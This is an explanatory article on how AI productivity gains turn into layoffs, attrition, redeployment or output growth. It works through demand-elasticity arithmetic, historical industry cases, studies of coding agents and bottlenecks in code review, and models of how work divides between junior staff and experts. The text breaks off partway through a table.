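# When AI tools make experts more productive: layoffs, redeployment and economy-wide productivity

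## What does it mean for AI to displace a worker?

Technological displacement is the loss of work to machines or software. Economists have debated it through successive waves of automation, and generative AI revived the debate in the 2020s. Generative AI tools such as ChatGPT produce text, images and computer code on request, which lets some workers do the same work in less time. An employer whose staff work faster can sell more with the same people, keep output level with fewer people, or do something in between. Some of these choices put people out of work, while others don't change employment.

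### Jobs as bundles of tasks

Older economic models barely represent displacement. *AI and jobs* (del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues, 2025), a review of theory and evidence, starts with the growth models of the 1950s, in which an economy turns capital and labour into output and better technology gets more output from both. The simplest version assumes that everyone has work, so technology directly affects wages and nobody can lose a job to it. Later versions let employers replace people with machines, easily in some cases (a cashier with a self-checkout) and hardly at all in others (a pilot with an autopilot), but they still treat labour as a single input.

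The task framework treats an occupation as a bundle of tasks, and technology acts on those tasks rather than on the occupation as a whole. A customer support agent, for example, answers routine questions, looks up accounts, works out why a product has failed, writes a note on each case, decides who gets a refund and calms angry callers. A language model can do some of these tasks alone and help with more of them, but the company may not want to hand over others, such as deciding refunds.

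Automation means AI doing a task in place of a worker, as when a chatbot resets a password without an agent. Augmentation means AI helping a worker who still does the task, as when software drafts a reply that an agent corrects and sends. One job can include both. *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (Kemp, 2026), written for the polling firm Gallup, reports that frequent users of AI spend less time searching and writing, while most notice no change in collaboration or mental effort. This is roughly what one would expect if AI affects particular tasks within a job.

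According to the study *How AI Is Reconfiguring Work in India* (2026), a whole job disappears when the tasks left for humans are too few or too intermittent to sustain a dedicated role. For example, if three workers each lose two-thirds of their tasks, the remaining tasks are enough work for one.

AI can reduce the number of workers an employer needs even when it augments their work rather than automating it. *What is really happening to jobs?*, a review of the evidence on AI and employment by the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research, includes a study of a large call centre where an AI assistant raised support agents' productivity by 15% on average. The assistant replaced nobody. In a hypothetical centre, 100 agents each resolve 20 issues a day, or 2,000 in all. After a 15% gain, each resolves 23, so 87 agents can handle the same 2,000 issues and 13 posts become surplus. If customers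 bring 2,300 issues instead, all 100 agents are still needed. The outcome depends partly on demand elasticity, the percentage rise in quantity sold when the price falls by one percent, and partly on reinstatement, the creation of new tasks for people that offsets the tasks lost to machines.

### Why exposure is not job loss

Displacement is the loss of a job, or of an opening that would have existed, because technology does the work. This includes the case of a graduate who would have joined the support centre next year but now finds no vacancy, even though nobody was dismissed. *The Capability Ladder* (2026), a paper on curriculum design, instead uses the word only for the net fall in demand for labour once all the effects of AI have combined. On that definition, displacement in an occupation can be zero while particular people in it lose their jobs.

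Most forecasts of displacement begin with exposure, a score for how much of an occupation's work AI could do or is observed doing. *GPTs are GPTs* (2023), an early study of this kind, rightly refers in its subtitle to "labor market impact potential", because a high score shows only that AI could take on or speed up many of the tasks. Before anyone loses a job, the employer has to adopt the technology, the technology has to save real time in that workplace, and the employer has to respond to the saving by cutting staff. As del Rio-Chanona and colleagues point out, the usual scores cover feasibility but leave out the legal, economic and social factors that determine how likely adoption is and how fast it happens.

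Surveys can measure the gap between what AI could do at work and what workers use it for. In *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) used the Real-Time Population Survey, a recurring online survey of American adults aged 18 to 64. They showed workers the ten most important tasks in their occupation, taken from a government database, and asked which ones they regularly did and which of those they used generative AI for. Scores of occupations' exposure to AI accounted for between 5% and 53% of the variation in use across occupations, depending on the score. Clerical jobs stood out for having high scores but low use, which the researchers think may reflect modest technical skills and barriers such as data privacy rules. No task had more than 70% of the workers who regularly did it using generative AI for it.

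Measures of AI exposure also differ from one another. According to a review of recent research by Brookings, the Washington think tank, results can change with the measure a researcher picks, and exposed occupations differ from others in ways unrelated to AI, such as how much employers over-hired during the pandemic. A correlation between exposure and falling employment is therefore a reason to investigate further, but it doesn't establish that AI caused the decline.

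### What a firm can do with saved time

If the support centre's gain is real, its managers can use it in at least eight ways, which they can combine. The table applies each one to the 100 agents and shows where an outsider would see the result.

| Use of the saved time | In the support centre | Layoff counts | Payroll records | Unemployment figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More output | 100 agents resolve 2,300 issues a day | No | No | No |
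| Better output | 100 agents take more care over 2,000 issues | No | No | No |
| Slack | 100 agents resolve 2,000 issues at an easier pace | No | No | No |
| Shorter hours | 100 agents work seven hours instead of eight | No | Yes, if paid hours fall | No |
| Internal redeployment | 13 agents move to the sales department | No | Only where records list occupations | No |
| Fewer hires | The centre drops a plan to grow to 115 agents | No | Yes, as slower growth | Only if the people not hired are out of work and looking |
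| Attrition | 13 agents quit or retire and nobody replaces them | No | Yes, as a fall in headcount | Only if would-be replacements are out of work and looking |
| Layoffs | The centre dismisses 13 agents | Yes | Yes | Yes, while they look for work |

A layoff is a dismissal for lack of work. Attrition shrinks a workforce without dismissals, because the employer does not replace workers who leave. Redeployment is a displaced worker's move to other work, either within the same firm (internal) or elsewhere (external).

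None of the three sources shows more output, better output or slack. Fewer hires and attrition do displace people, but probably only payroll records would show them, as employment that stayed flat or slowly fell, and those records don't give the reasons. SIEPR cites human resources executives who see AI's effects mostly in merged roles and avoided hiring, and a count of layoffs would miss most of these effects.

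The St. Louis Fed's *New Survey Findings on AI Adoption and Its Effects on Employment* (2026) includes real cases of several rows in the table, drawn from a May 2026 survey of businesses in Missouri, Arkansas and neighbouring states. One professional services firm credited AI with supporting 35% revenue growth in a year with no added staff. An accounting firm gained 30% to 40% in capacity and had less need for a planned expansion. A restaurant operator said that AI order-taking had eliminated a drive-thru position, which might mean a layoff, a transfer or an unfilled vacancy. For the next year, 49% of respondents expected no noticeable effect on staffing and nearly 20% expected slight reductions. These are employers' own accounts from one region, so they are better evidence that these kinds of cases occur than of how common each kind is.

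Slack may be large and is easy to overlook. Suh and Oh (2026), in *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time*, surveyed 5,512 Korean workers for the Bank of Korea in May and June 2025. Among those who had used generative AI in the previous week, working time (not counting breaks and idle time) fell by 3.8% on average, although about half saw little or no change. Users also rated their current output against a pre-AI level of 100. The correlation between time saved and change in output was 0.008, effectively zero. Suh and Oh conclude that workers took the gain mainly as leisure on the job. That conclusion is uncertain because people rated their own output from memory, and noisy answers would also pull the correlation towards zero. Slack may not be permanent either, since a manager who finds that the agents finish by three o'clock can still choose any other row of the table.

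Workers can also put the time they save back into their work. *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (2025) found that office staff who regularly used Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant, spent 3.6 fewer hours a week on email, a 31% drop, with no similar change in time spent on meetings or word processing. In principle, when a task gets faster, the total time spent on it can rise or fall, because people may choose to do more of it. AI may not shorten the working day either. Brookings cites a 2025 study by Jiang and colleagues in which exposure to AI was associated with longer working hours.

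### Productivity at the task, the firm and the economy

Labour productivity is output per hour worked or per employed person. Total factor productivity (TFP) is output relative to all inputs, capital as well as labour. A standard textbook formula connects the two. Write output as Y = A × K^α × L^(1−α), where K is capital, L is labour, α is capital's share of income and A is TFP. Dividing by L gives

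Y/L = A × (K/L)^α

so output per worker rises either because A rises or because each worker has more capital to work with. If α is one-third, 3% more capital per worker adds about 1% to labour productivity with no change in TFP. The distinction matters for AI because the servers that run it are themselves capital. A country can raise output per worker by buying a great many of them, without getting any more from its inputs taken together.

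AI can speed up a task without raising the firm's productivity. If the agent closes cases faster but the saved minutes become slack, the firm's output per paid hour does not rise. Gallup's figures are consistent with such a gap. In May 2026, according to Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence*, 65% of employees in organisations that had implemented AI said it had helped their productivity, but only 14% strongly agreed that it had transformed how work gets done there. SIEPR lists other obstacles, including steps in a process that AI cannot yet speed up and the cost of reorganising, which can lower a firm's measured productivity at first.

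For the economy, it also matters where the displaced workers go. If the support centre dismisses 13 agents and still clears 2,000 issues, its labour productivity is up 15%. While those 13 are out of work, the country produces no more than before, but output per employed person rises because fewer people are employed. Once they find other work, national output grows by whatever they produce there. If their new jobs are much less productive than average, output per worker may fall even as total output rises.

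### How far AI use had spread by late 2026

In August 2026, 40.5% of employed American adults used generative AI for work, according to Harvard University's *GenAI Adoption Tracker*, which reports results from the Real-Time Population Survey. They used it for only about 5% of all working hours. *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work*, a quarterly series on FRED, the Federal Reserve's data service, starts at 33.3% in the third quarter of 2024 and reaches 45.2% in the second quarter of 2026, so the August figure is a decline. But the series also dipped in late 2024 and then rose for six straight quarters, so one low reading is weak evidence that use has peaked. Gallup, also in August, found that 53% of employees used AI at least a few times a year and 16% used it daily.

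Surveys of AI adoption give a wider range of estimates. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026), a Federal Reserve note, compares three surveys from the end of 2025. The Census Bureau's survey found that 18% of firms used AI. The Real-Time Population Survey found that 41% of workers used generative AI. A survey of executives found that firms that had adopted AI employed 78% of the labour force. Much of the difference comes from what each survey counts. A count of firms mostly reflects small businesses, because about 95% of American firms have fewer than 50 employees. Weighting by employment gives a higher figure because firms with 250 or more employees, which adopt AI more often, account for 56% of employment.

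Allen thinks such differences in sampling and units are probably the main cause, but they cannot explain the whole gap. When *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, weighted the Bureau's own answers by employment, the rate rose from 18% to 32%, still far below 78%. Question wording must explain some of the rest. In November 2025 the Bureau switched from asking about AI "in producing goods or services" to asking about AI in any business function, and the reported rate in manufacturing more than doubled. Executives may also feel pressure to report using AI. Allen recommends the Census figure for the share of businesses using AI, the worker survey for the share of people using it, and the executives' figure as an upper bound on how many workers have access.

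None of the worker surveys would detect a chatbot that answers customers before a human agent is involved, because no employee uses it. So an occupation can lose work to automation while its workers report little use of AI.

A worker's productivity gain affects national output through the employer's staffing decision and the next job of anyone displaced. The gain can be lost at any stage. The support agent's 15% may become slack time and leave the payroll unchanged, or the centre may cut 13 posts and the people who held them may produce nothing for a year. The staffing decision comes soonest after the gain itself, and it depends first on whether customers want more of the service once it costs less to provide.

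## When does a productivity gain reduce the number of jobs?

A productivity gain reduces the number of jobs when sales grow by less than output per worker. Faster work lowers the cost of each unit, which raises sales mainly by lowering the price. How much sales rise depends on how much of the cost is labour, how much of the saving the firm passes on, and how strongly customers react to a lower price.

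### The break-even elasticity

Write L for the number of workers, A for output per worker and q for total output, so that L = q/A. The notation d ln A means a small proportional change in A (0.01 is a rise of 1%). Then

d ln L = d ln q − d ln A

Suppose labour makes up a share s of the cost of each unit. When output per worker rises by d ln A, unit cost falls by s × d ln A. If the firm passes on a fraction φ of that saving, its price falls by φs × d ln A. With a demand elasticity of ε, sales rise by φsε × d ln A. Substituting this for d ln q gives

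d ln L = (φsε − 1) × d ln A

Employment grows if φsε is above 1 and shrinks if it is below 1, so the break-even elasticity is 1/(φs). Bessen (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs*, derives the simplest version, in which labour is the only cost (s = 1) and competition makes firms pass the whole saving on in lower prices (φ = 1), so the break-even elasticity is 1.

Suppose a translation agency charges $100 per document and has 100 translators, who each finish one document a day. A free AI tool raises each translator's output to 1.25 documents a day. If wages are the agency's only cost and it passes on the full saving, the price falls to $80. At a second agency, wages make up $60 of each $100 and the other costs don't change, so the price falls only to $88. The table gives the results for several elasticities.

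| Demand elasticity | Documents sold a day, labour the only cost | Translators needed | Documents sold a day, labour 60% of cost | Translators needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 80 | 100 | 80 |
| 0.5 | 112 | 89 | 107 | 85 |
| 1 | 125 | 100 | 114 | 91 |
| 2 | 156 | 125 | 129 | 103 |

When labour is 60% of cost, the break-even elasticity is 1/0.6, or about 1.67. (For a 25% gain it is nearer 1.75, because labour's share of cost shrinks as the translators get faster.) If the second agency also keeps half the saving as profit, the break-even rises to about 3.3. If it keeps all of the saving, the price stays the same and 80 translators are enough at any elasticity.

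Labour's share matters most for staff whose wages are a small part of what the customer pays. If support agents account for 5% of the cost of a phone, making them more productive barely lowers its price, and the elasticity of demand would have to be 20 for extra phone sales to keep them all busy.

The formula holds wages and quality constant. But as Bessen points out, technology can also improve quality, customisation or speed of delivery, and any of these can raise sales without a price cut. The formula also covers only the jobs in one firm or industry. To estimate whether other occupations absorb the people who leave, economists need an economy-wide model, such as the one in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026).

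### When attrition is enough

At an elasticity of 0.5, the first agency has 11 surplus posts. If 11% of its translators quit in a year and it replaces none, it reaches 89 translators with almost no dismissals. That quit rate is a cautious assumption, since American workers quit at an average rate of 2.0% a month in 2025, or roughly 24% a year, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Annual average quits rates by industry and region, not seasonally adjusted*. At that pace the agency would reach 89 in about six months.

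A bigger cut or a tighter deadline makes dismissals more likely. With an elasticity of zero, the agency has 20 surplus posts, and quits at 11% a year would take about two years to remove them. Attrition has also slowed since 2021, when the national rate was 2.7% a month. Quits don't necessarily happen in the jobs employers want to cut. Even where attrition is enough to avoid dismissals, the 11 lost openings still count as displacement.

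### One firm and its industry

Customers who find one translation agency expensive can switch to another more easily than they can do without translation or settle for a substitute. Demand for one firm's output is therefore more elastic than demand for the whole industry's, so the same productivity gain can add jobs at the firm while removing them from the industry.

Suppose there are ten identical agencies with 100 translators each, and the elasticity of demand for translation as a whole is 0.5. Customers switch readily between agencies, so a 1% difference in price changes relative sales by 4%. One agency adopts the AI tool and cuts its price by 20%. In a standard demand model, it grows to about 176 translators, while each of its nine rivals shrinks to about 90. The industry now employs about 985 people, 15 fewer than before. Once all ten agencies have adopted the tool, none has a price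 advantage and each employs about 89 translators.

Each agency has a reason to adopt AI even though the industry will end up smaller, because agencies that hold out lose customers to those that adopt. Growth at adopting firms is therefore poor evidence about total employment. PYMNTS's *AI Adoption Fuels Hiring, Not Layoffs, New Data Shows* reports that heavy spenders on AI have added staff, but they could do so while their industry as a whole loses jobs.

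*Displacement Is Endogenous* (Fofanah, 2026) simulates a labour market in which AI systems compete with 300 people for positions at 25 firms. When AI cost 70% of the human wage and each firm's demand had an elasticity of 1.5, unemployment rose by 7.2 percentage points. At an elasticity of 8, it rose by 0.3 points, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. People lost jobs even at elasticities above 1 because AI systems filled whole positions, about a third of the total by the end of the run. At the lowest elasticity, 1.5, reduced hiring accounted for 13.0 of the 21.6 lost jobs and layoffs for the rest. Unemployment rose more when AI was more expensive, because firms had less reason to expand. At an elasticity of 2, raising the cost of AI to the full human wage increased the effect from 4.1 to 9.2 points.

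Fofanah chose stylised parameters, so the results illustrate a mechanism and aren't a forecast. The high elasticities are also hard to apply to a whole economy, because in practice much of a firm's elasticity comes from taking customers from competitors, while every simulated firm can expand without doing so. The simulation therefore probably understates displacement in an industry where every firm adopts AI.

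### How demand runs out

An industry's elasticity can change a lot over time. The American broadwoven textile industry employed more than 300,000 production workers in 1958 but only 16,000 by 2011. Productivity growth contributed to that decline, but it had been just as fast while the industry was growing. Bessen reports that during the nineteenth century, labour productivity in cotton textiles rose nearly thirtyfold and consumption of cotton cloth rose a hundredfold. Output grew faster than productivity, so the mills needed more workers.

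Bessen estimated that the elasticity of demand fell in three American industries: from 2.13 in 1810 to 0.02 in 1995 for cotton, from 3.49 in 1860 to 0.16 in 1982 for steel, and from 6.77 in 1910 to 0.15 in 2007 for cars. If labour is the only cost and producers pass the full saving on to customers through lower prices, a 10% productivity gain raises cotton employment by about 11% at the 1810 elasticity and cuts it by nearly 10% at the 1995 elasticity.

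The explanation is that people value some uses of a product more than others. A first set of clothes is worth a great deal, while cloth curtains are worth buying only when cloth is cheap. When the price is high, most uses aren't worth the money, so a price cut brings in many new ones, but once the price is low, people already have nearly everything they want from the product.

A simple example shows how this makes the number of jobs rise and then fall. Suppose the possible uses of cloth are spread evenly in value from $0 to $10 a yard. Customers buy for every use worth more than the price p, so the elasticity is p/(10 − p). It is 4 at a price of $8, 1 at $5 and 0.25 at $2. If the mills employ 100 people when cloth costs $8 and productivity growth then lowers the price, they employ 156 at $5, 100 again at $2 and 56 at $1. Bessen proves that the elasticity also falls from above 1 to below 1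 for several other common distributions of value.

Bessen's curves fit the data on consumption per head very closely, but close fits are easy to get for long series that mostly move in one direction, and Bessen calls the elasticities very rough. The stronger evidence for the model is that rival explanations do not account well for the timing. Fast productivity growth alone cannot explain why textile employment rose for decades before it fell. Treating cloth as a necessity cannot explain it either, because people spend a shrinking share of income on necessities as they get richer, and nineteenth-century consumers spent a growing share on cloth. Trade explains part of the later losses, and employment fell below the model's predictions in steel after 1982 and in textiles after 1995.

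Commentators on AI now disagree about the same question. Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, argued in April 2026 that cheaper legal, consulting and financial services will follow the Jevons paradox, named after the economist who observed in 1865 that more efficient steam engines had increased Britain's use of coal. In the paradox, elasticity is above 1, with coal as the input instead of labour. Fortune (2026) objects that customers may already have most of the legal memos and financial models they want. It points out that cash machines did not increase the number of bank tellers in the long run, and that bookkeepers lost jobs to accounting software while the wider accounting industry grew.

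In radiology, by contrast, American hospitals offered a record 1,451 training posts in 2025, up 5.2% in a year, according to ProMarket, although the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton had said in 2016 that training new radiologists should stop. The increase is consistent with a large unmet demand for scans, but the number of training posts isn't enough to separate the effect of AI from that of an ageing population or other factors that increase hospital use.

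In a column for the economic policy site VoxEU, Bessen expects automation to raise employment in industries with substantial unmet demand. None of these cases measures unmet demand for the services that AI makes cheaper, so the historical pattern is a reason to look for such demand but can't predict its size. Even highly elastic demand protects jobs only while people still do part of the work. Of the 271 occupations in the 1950 census, Bessen finds only one, elevator operator, that disappeared largely because of automation. In 2019, Bessen expected AI to continue this pattern of automating occupations only partly for the next ten or twenty years, but that was before AI agents could write and submit software changes on their own.

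### Which tasks AI takes over

Demand for a product can grow while demand for one of the occupations behind it falls. Hampole, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Labor Market*, model this by asking how evenly AI affects the tasks in a job. Let e_j be the improvement in the technology that can do task j, and w_j the importance of that task, with the weights adding up to 1. Two numbers describe the job:

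mean exposure: m = Σ w_j × e_j

concentration: C = Σ w_j × (e_j − m)²

Consider a support agent with four equally important tasks. A chatbot that improves the technology for each task by 0.2 gives m = 0.2 and C = 0. Software that improves it by 0.8 for one task, and does nothing for the other three, gives the same mean but a concentration of 0.12. In the second case the agent can move the freed time to the remaining tasks, where it still adds value. In the first there is nowhere better to move it. To a first approximation, the model gives

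change in employment = −a × m + b × C + growth of the firm + economy-wide effects

The coefficient b is positive, and a is also positive if AI replaces labour within a task more easily than the firm can substitute the occupation's cheaper output for that of other occupations. This condition is a version of the break-even condition, with the firm as the customer.

To test the model, Hampole and colleagues searched the LinkedIn profiles of people at listed American companies for employees who build AI systems. They used a language model to extract what each system was for, which gave them more than a million uses of AI, and matched these to about 20,000 task descriptions in a government database of occupations. Because companies use AI differently, two people with the same job title at Walmart and JPMorgan can have different exposure to AI.

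Companies don't adopt AI at random, so a simple comparison could confuse its effects with those of good management or slow growth. The researchers therefore looked at where each company had recruited graduates in 2005–2009, before modern AI tools spread. Some of those universities later produced many AI specialists, which made adoption cheaper for companies that already hired there. BNY Mellon and State Street, for example, are similar banks, but BNY Mellon recruited mostly around Pennsylvania, New York and New Jersey, while State Street recruited mostly in New England. The researchers measured each occupation's exposure to AI by how other companies applied AI to it.

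A one-standard-deviation rise in mean exposure reduced an occupation's share of employment within the firm by about 14.5% over five years, while the same rise in concentration increased it by about 7.5%. A one-standard-deviation rise in a company's AI adoption added 9.7 percentage points to its revenue growth over five years and 6.8 points to its employment growth. These figures come from separate regressions and can't strictly be added together, but they are large enough to offset each other in many jobs. Profits rose roughly in line with sales, which suggests that companies did not keep most of the savings as higher margins.

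Business and financial jobs still fell by 2.2% relative to the average, while legal jobs grew by 7.6%. Food preparation and serving jobs fell by 4.6% even though AI did little of their work, largely because their employers rarely adopted it and grew more slowly. These employers resemble the nine translation agencies that lost customers to the tenth, although the estimates also compare companies in different industries.

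The results hold when the researchers drop the 50 universities that produced the most AI workers, the 50 companies that employed the most, and high-technology industries. But they are all relative, because the method removes anything that affected every job in a given year. The gains and losses therefore sum to zero and cannot show whether AI raised or lowered total employment. The data end in 2023 and mostly predate generative AI. The estimates for occupations also leave out computing jobs, because many people in them build or maintain AI. These are among the jobs where generative AI has since advanced furthest.

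### Bottlenecks after the faster task

Software development shows how much of a gain in one task can disappear before the product is finished. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) tracked more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, where programmers store and share code. It compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer one year earlier who never adopted it. The tools were autocomplete, which suggests code as the developer types; agents that edit code while the developer supervises; and agents that carry out a task alone.

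The table shows the gains at successive stages, from writing code to releasing software. A commit is a saved set of changes, and a pull request is a request for colleagues to review changes before they are added to the main project.

| Stage | Autocomplete alone | All three kinds of tool |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | +228% | about +1,630% |
| Files changed | +51% | about +290% |
| Commits | +36% | about +180% |
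| Pull requests | +11% | about +150% |
| Projects worked on | +14% | about +50% |
| Releases | +10% | about +30% |

The right-hand column adds up effects from different groups of developers, so it is less certain than the left. Developers may also adopt new tools just before busy periods. Demirer and colleagues checked this with Docker, a popular tool that doesn't use AI, and found 23% more commits about half a year after adoption. Even if busy periods explain all of that increase, most of the increase in commits with AI remains.

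Gains shrink along the chain because people still have to review, combine and test the code. The Economic Innovation Group's *The Last Ten Per Cent* traces the general idea to Michael Kremer's O-ring model, in which one weak link lowers the value of the whole effort. For software, Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the output of one stage and human effort at the next, so more code is a poor substitute for more reviewing. By their estimates, if human effort at the next stage stays the same, doubling the output of one stage raises the output of the next by about 43%, and even an unlimited supply of code would raise it by only about 59%.

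For employment, the relevant A is finished output per worker. A software firm with 100 developers, labour as its only cost, full pass-through and a demand elasticity of 0.5 would need 88 developers if the productivity gain were the 30% rise in releases, but 60 if it were the 180% rise in commits. Neither figure allows for changes in the quality or size of a release, which the study measures only indirectly.

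The extra software has not attracted many extra users either. New apps on Apple's App Store rose from between 30,000 and 50,000 a month in 2023 and early 2025 to about 100,000 in April 2026. Yet total use of each month's new apps in their first three months, measured by ratings or downloads, did not rise on Apple's, Google's or Chrome's store. On Apple's store, the share of new apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from about 79% to 86%. This could mean that people already have nearly all the apps they want, that many of the new apps are poor, or that good apps take longer than three months to find an audience. Demirer and colleagues cannot tell which explanation is right, and their data leave out most of the software that companies commission or build for their own use.

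A firm can respond to a bottleneck by moving people to it. Eastwood's *AI boosts worker productivity*, an article for MIT's business school, reports Demirer's advice to make development teams smaller and put more resources into merging, releasing and maintaining software. A firm could retrain some developers for those stages, hire new people, or keep everyone and run more teams on more projects. The bottleneck may move, though. Autocomplete only speeds up writing code, while newer agents also prepare commits and pull requests, leaving people with more reviewing and less of the work that comes before it.

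## Do the gains go to experts, and does work then concentrate among fewer of them?

Beginners gained most from the first generative AI tools. Newer studies of AI agents no longer show a clear advantage for beginners, and a few find that experienced workers gain more. Whether work then concentrates among fewer experts depends largely on how firms use AI. Firms need fewer experts if AI helps junior staff solve more problems themselves, but fewer juniors if AI does the juniors' work while someone checks the results.

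### Early trials favoured beginners

Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond found that the call-centre AI assistant raised productivity by 15% on average, but the gains were very uneven. *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* (2026) reports that novices gained 34%. Ide and Talamàs's *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* (2025) notes that experienced agents gained very little. A likely reason is that the assistant suggested good practice that experienced agents had already learned.

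Trials of GitHub Copilot, at the time mainly an autocomplete tool, had similar results. In an early experiment with 95 developers, those with Copilot finished a task 56% faster, according to *Adoption of Generative Artificial Intelligence in the German Software Engineering Industry* (2026). In later trials with 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and an electronics manufacturer, the average gain was 26%, according to *One Developer Is All You Need* (2026). Junior developers gained 21% to 40% and senior developers 7% to 16%. Less experienced developers were also more likely to adopt the tool, according to MIT Sloan.

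In an early 2025 trial by the AI evaluator METR, AI tools made experienced open-source programmers 19% slower at fixing problems in their own projects, although the programmers believed they were working faster. They already knew their code very well, so they had less to gain from the AI's suggestions but still had to spend time reading them. The tools have improved a great deal since then, so the result is weak evidence about current ones.

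### Experience and AI agents

A developer working with a coding agent describes a task, lets the agent write the code, and decides whether to keep it. Judging code therefore matters more than writing it quickly, which might favour experienced developers.

Suproteem Sarkar, an economist at the University of Chicago, studied tens of thousands of users of Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent. Companies merged 39% more pull requests after the agent became the default, according to Schulz's *The productivity impact of coding agents*, which Cursor published. The comparison covered 24 organisations with access to the platform and 8 without. Developers with 6.6 more years of experience accepted the agent's code at a 6% higher rate, according to RDEL's newsletter summary, *What skills become most valuable when developers work with AI agents?*. With autocomplete, less experienced developers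 had accepted more. LeadDev reports that experienced developers also asked the agent for plans and explanations more often.

A 6% difference is small, and accepting more code doesn't necessarily mean producing more. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) measured output more directly. It followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The researchers compared each developer's monthly pull requests before and after they started using AI, and subtracted the change among colleagues whose AI use stayed the same.

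| Level | Developers | Rise in pull requests after adopting AI |
|---|---|---|
| Individual contributor | 163 | 27% |
| Senior engineer | 110 | 42% |
| Staff engineer | 55 | 39% |
| Principal engineer | 16 | 38% |
| Manager | 42 | 86% |

The differences among the four engineering levels are not statistically significant, so we can't conclude from the table that experts gain more. But there is also no sign of the large advantage juniors had in the Copilot trials. Managers may stand out because many had written little code before, so even a small increase would be a large percentage rise.

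How much a developer used AI mattered more than seniority. The heaviest quarter of users roughly tripled their output, average users gained between 5% and 26%, and light users gained nothing. Some of this difference is probably because developers who are already productive have more occasions to use the tools.

Other evidence is mixed. Demirer and colleagues found larger percentage gains among less active developers on GitHub, but less active developers aren't necessarily junior. In work by Daniotti and colleagues (2026), cited by He and colleagues, the gains went mostly to experienced developers. *Can AI Agents Help Robotic Engineers?* (2026), a small two-day study at a company, found that an agent did not help developers finish more tasks, finish them sooner or write better software. The developers' inexperience with agents was a major factor, so experience with the tool may matter as well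 as experience in the job.

These studies provide stronger evidence that beginners have lost their advantage than that experts have gained one. Nearly all of the evidence on agents comes from software, where users can often test the output by running it.

### When review becomes the constraint

The company that He and colleagues studied eventually reached its target. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. Individual developers' use of AI accounts for a rise of about 46%. The rest of the increase happened for everyone at once in early 2026, so it could reflect better AI models, other changes at the company, or both.

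The total number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its earlier level, but the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5 times. Each reviewer therefore had about twice as many to handle. The company coped mostly by automating review:

| Share of pull requests with | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with written comments | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

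Pull requests written with AI also took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merge than similar ones by the same author. The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, although this measure misses slower problems, such as code that becomes hard to maintain. He and colleagues regard their estimates as an upper bound for the industry, because the company did not limit AI spending and had many new projects. Adopting AI raised output by 44% in code repositories created since 2022, compared with a statistically insignificant 12% in older ones.

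The pool of reviewers grew by half here, so reviewing did not concentrate among fewer people, but it may elsewhere. He and colleagues cite *AI-Assisted Programming Decreases the Productivity of Experienced Developers* (2025), which found that the extra code left maintenance to a shrinking pool of experienced reviewers. AI may also relieve some of the pressure on reviewers. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) reports that 79% of surveyed developers used AI to understand pull requests or guide their review, though far fewer let it write review comments on its own.

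### How many juniors one expert can support

In 2000, Luis Garicano introduced what is now economists' standard model of how firms divide work between juniors and experts. It starts from tacit knowledge, which people gain only through practice, unlike codified knowledge, which they can learn from a manual or a course. An expert can't write down in advance how to solve every hard problem, so juniors try each problem first and ask an expert about the ones they can't solve, which keeps the expert's time free for hard cases.

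Suppose each junior takes on one problem a day and solves a share z of them alone. The junior passes on the remaining 1 − z, and each request takes a fraction h of an expert's day. One junior therefore uses h(1 − z) of an expert's day, and the expert's span of control, the number of workers whose hard problems one expert can handle, is

n = 1 / (h(1 − z))

With h = 0.2 and z = 0.5, the span is 10, so a firm with 100 juniors needs 10 experts. If an AI assistant raises z to 0.75, the span doubles to 20 and the firm needs only 5 experts. Halving h to 0.1, perhaps because AI summarises each case before the expert sees it, has the same effect. If both happen, the span is 40 and 3 experts are more than enough.

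These figures hold the number of problems fixed. If the service becomes cheaper and customers bring twice as many problems, a firm with a span of 20 needs 200 juniors and all 10 of its experts. Work concentrates among fewer experts only if demand grows proportionally less than the span does.

The result is different if AI does the juniors' work. Suppose AI attempts all 100 problems and solves half of them, as the juniors did. An expert spends a tenth of a day checking each answer and a fifth of a day solving each problem that AI got wrong. Checking takes 10 expert days and solving the problems AI got wrong takes another 10, so the firm needs 20 experts and no juniors. Its total staff falls from 110 to 20, but the number of experts rises from 10 to 20.

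In general, if AI solves a share a of the problems and checking each answer takes a fraction v of an expert's day, the firm needs fewer experts than before only if

v < h(a − z)

If AI solves 90% of problems, the firm would need fewer than its original 10 experts only if checking takes less than 8% of a day. If checking takes 10%, it would need 12. A firm can save expert time by checking less thoroughly or by having AI do the checking, as the software company did with much of its code review, but then it may miss more mistakes.

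### Juniors who check the AI

Junior workers can do the checking instead of experts. *Generative AI and Organizational Structure in the Knowledge Economy* (Xu, Hou and colleagues, 2026) models a firm in which AI does the easiest tasks and junior workers check every result. The juniors also redo the tasks AI got wrong, attempt the harder ones and pass on whatever they can't solve. They can spot mistakes only in tasks they understand, so everyone the firm hires must understand at least the tasks that AI does.

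The table applies the model's formulas to 100 problems, using one of the paper's parameter sets and an AI error rate of 10%. "Knowledge" is the share of problems a junior could solve without help.

| Share of tasks AI does | Juniors | Experts | Juniors per expert | Juniors' knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 30 | 3.4 | 41% |
| 40% | 79 | 24 | 3.3 | 51% |
| 80% | 58 | 10 | 5.8 | 80% |

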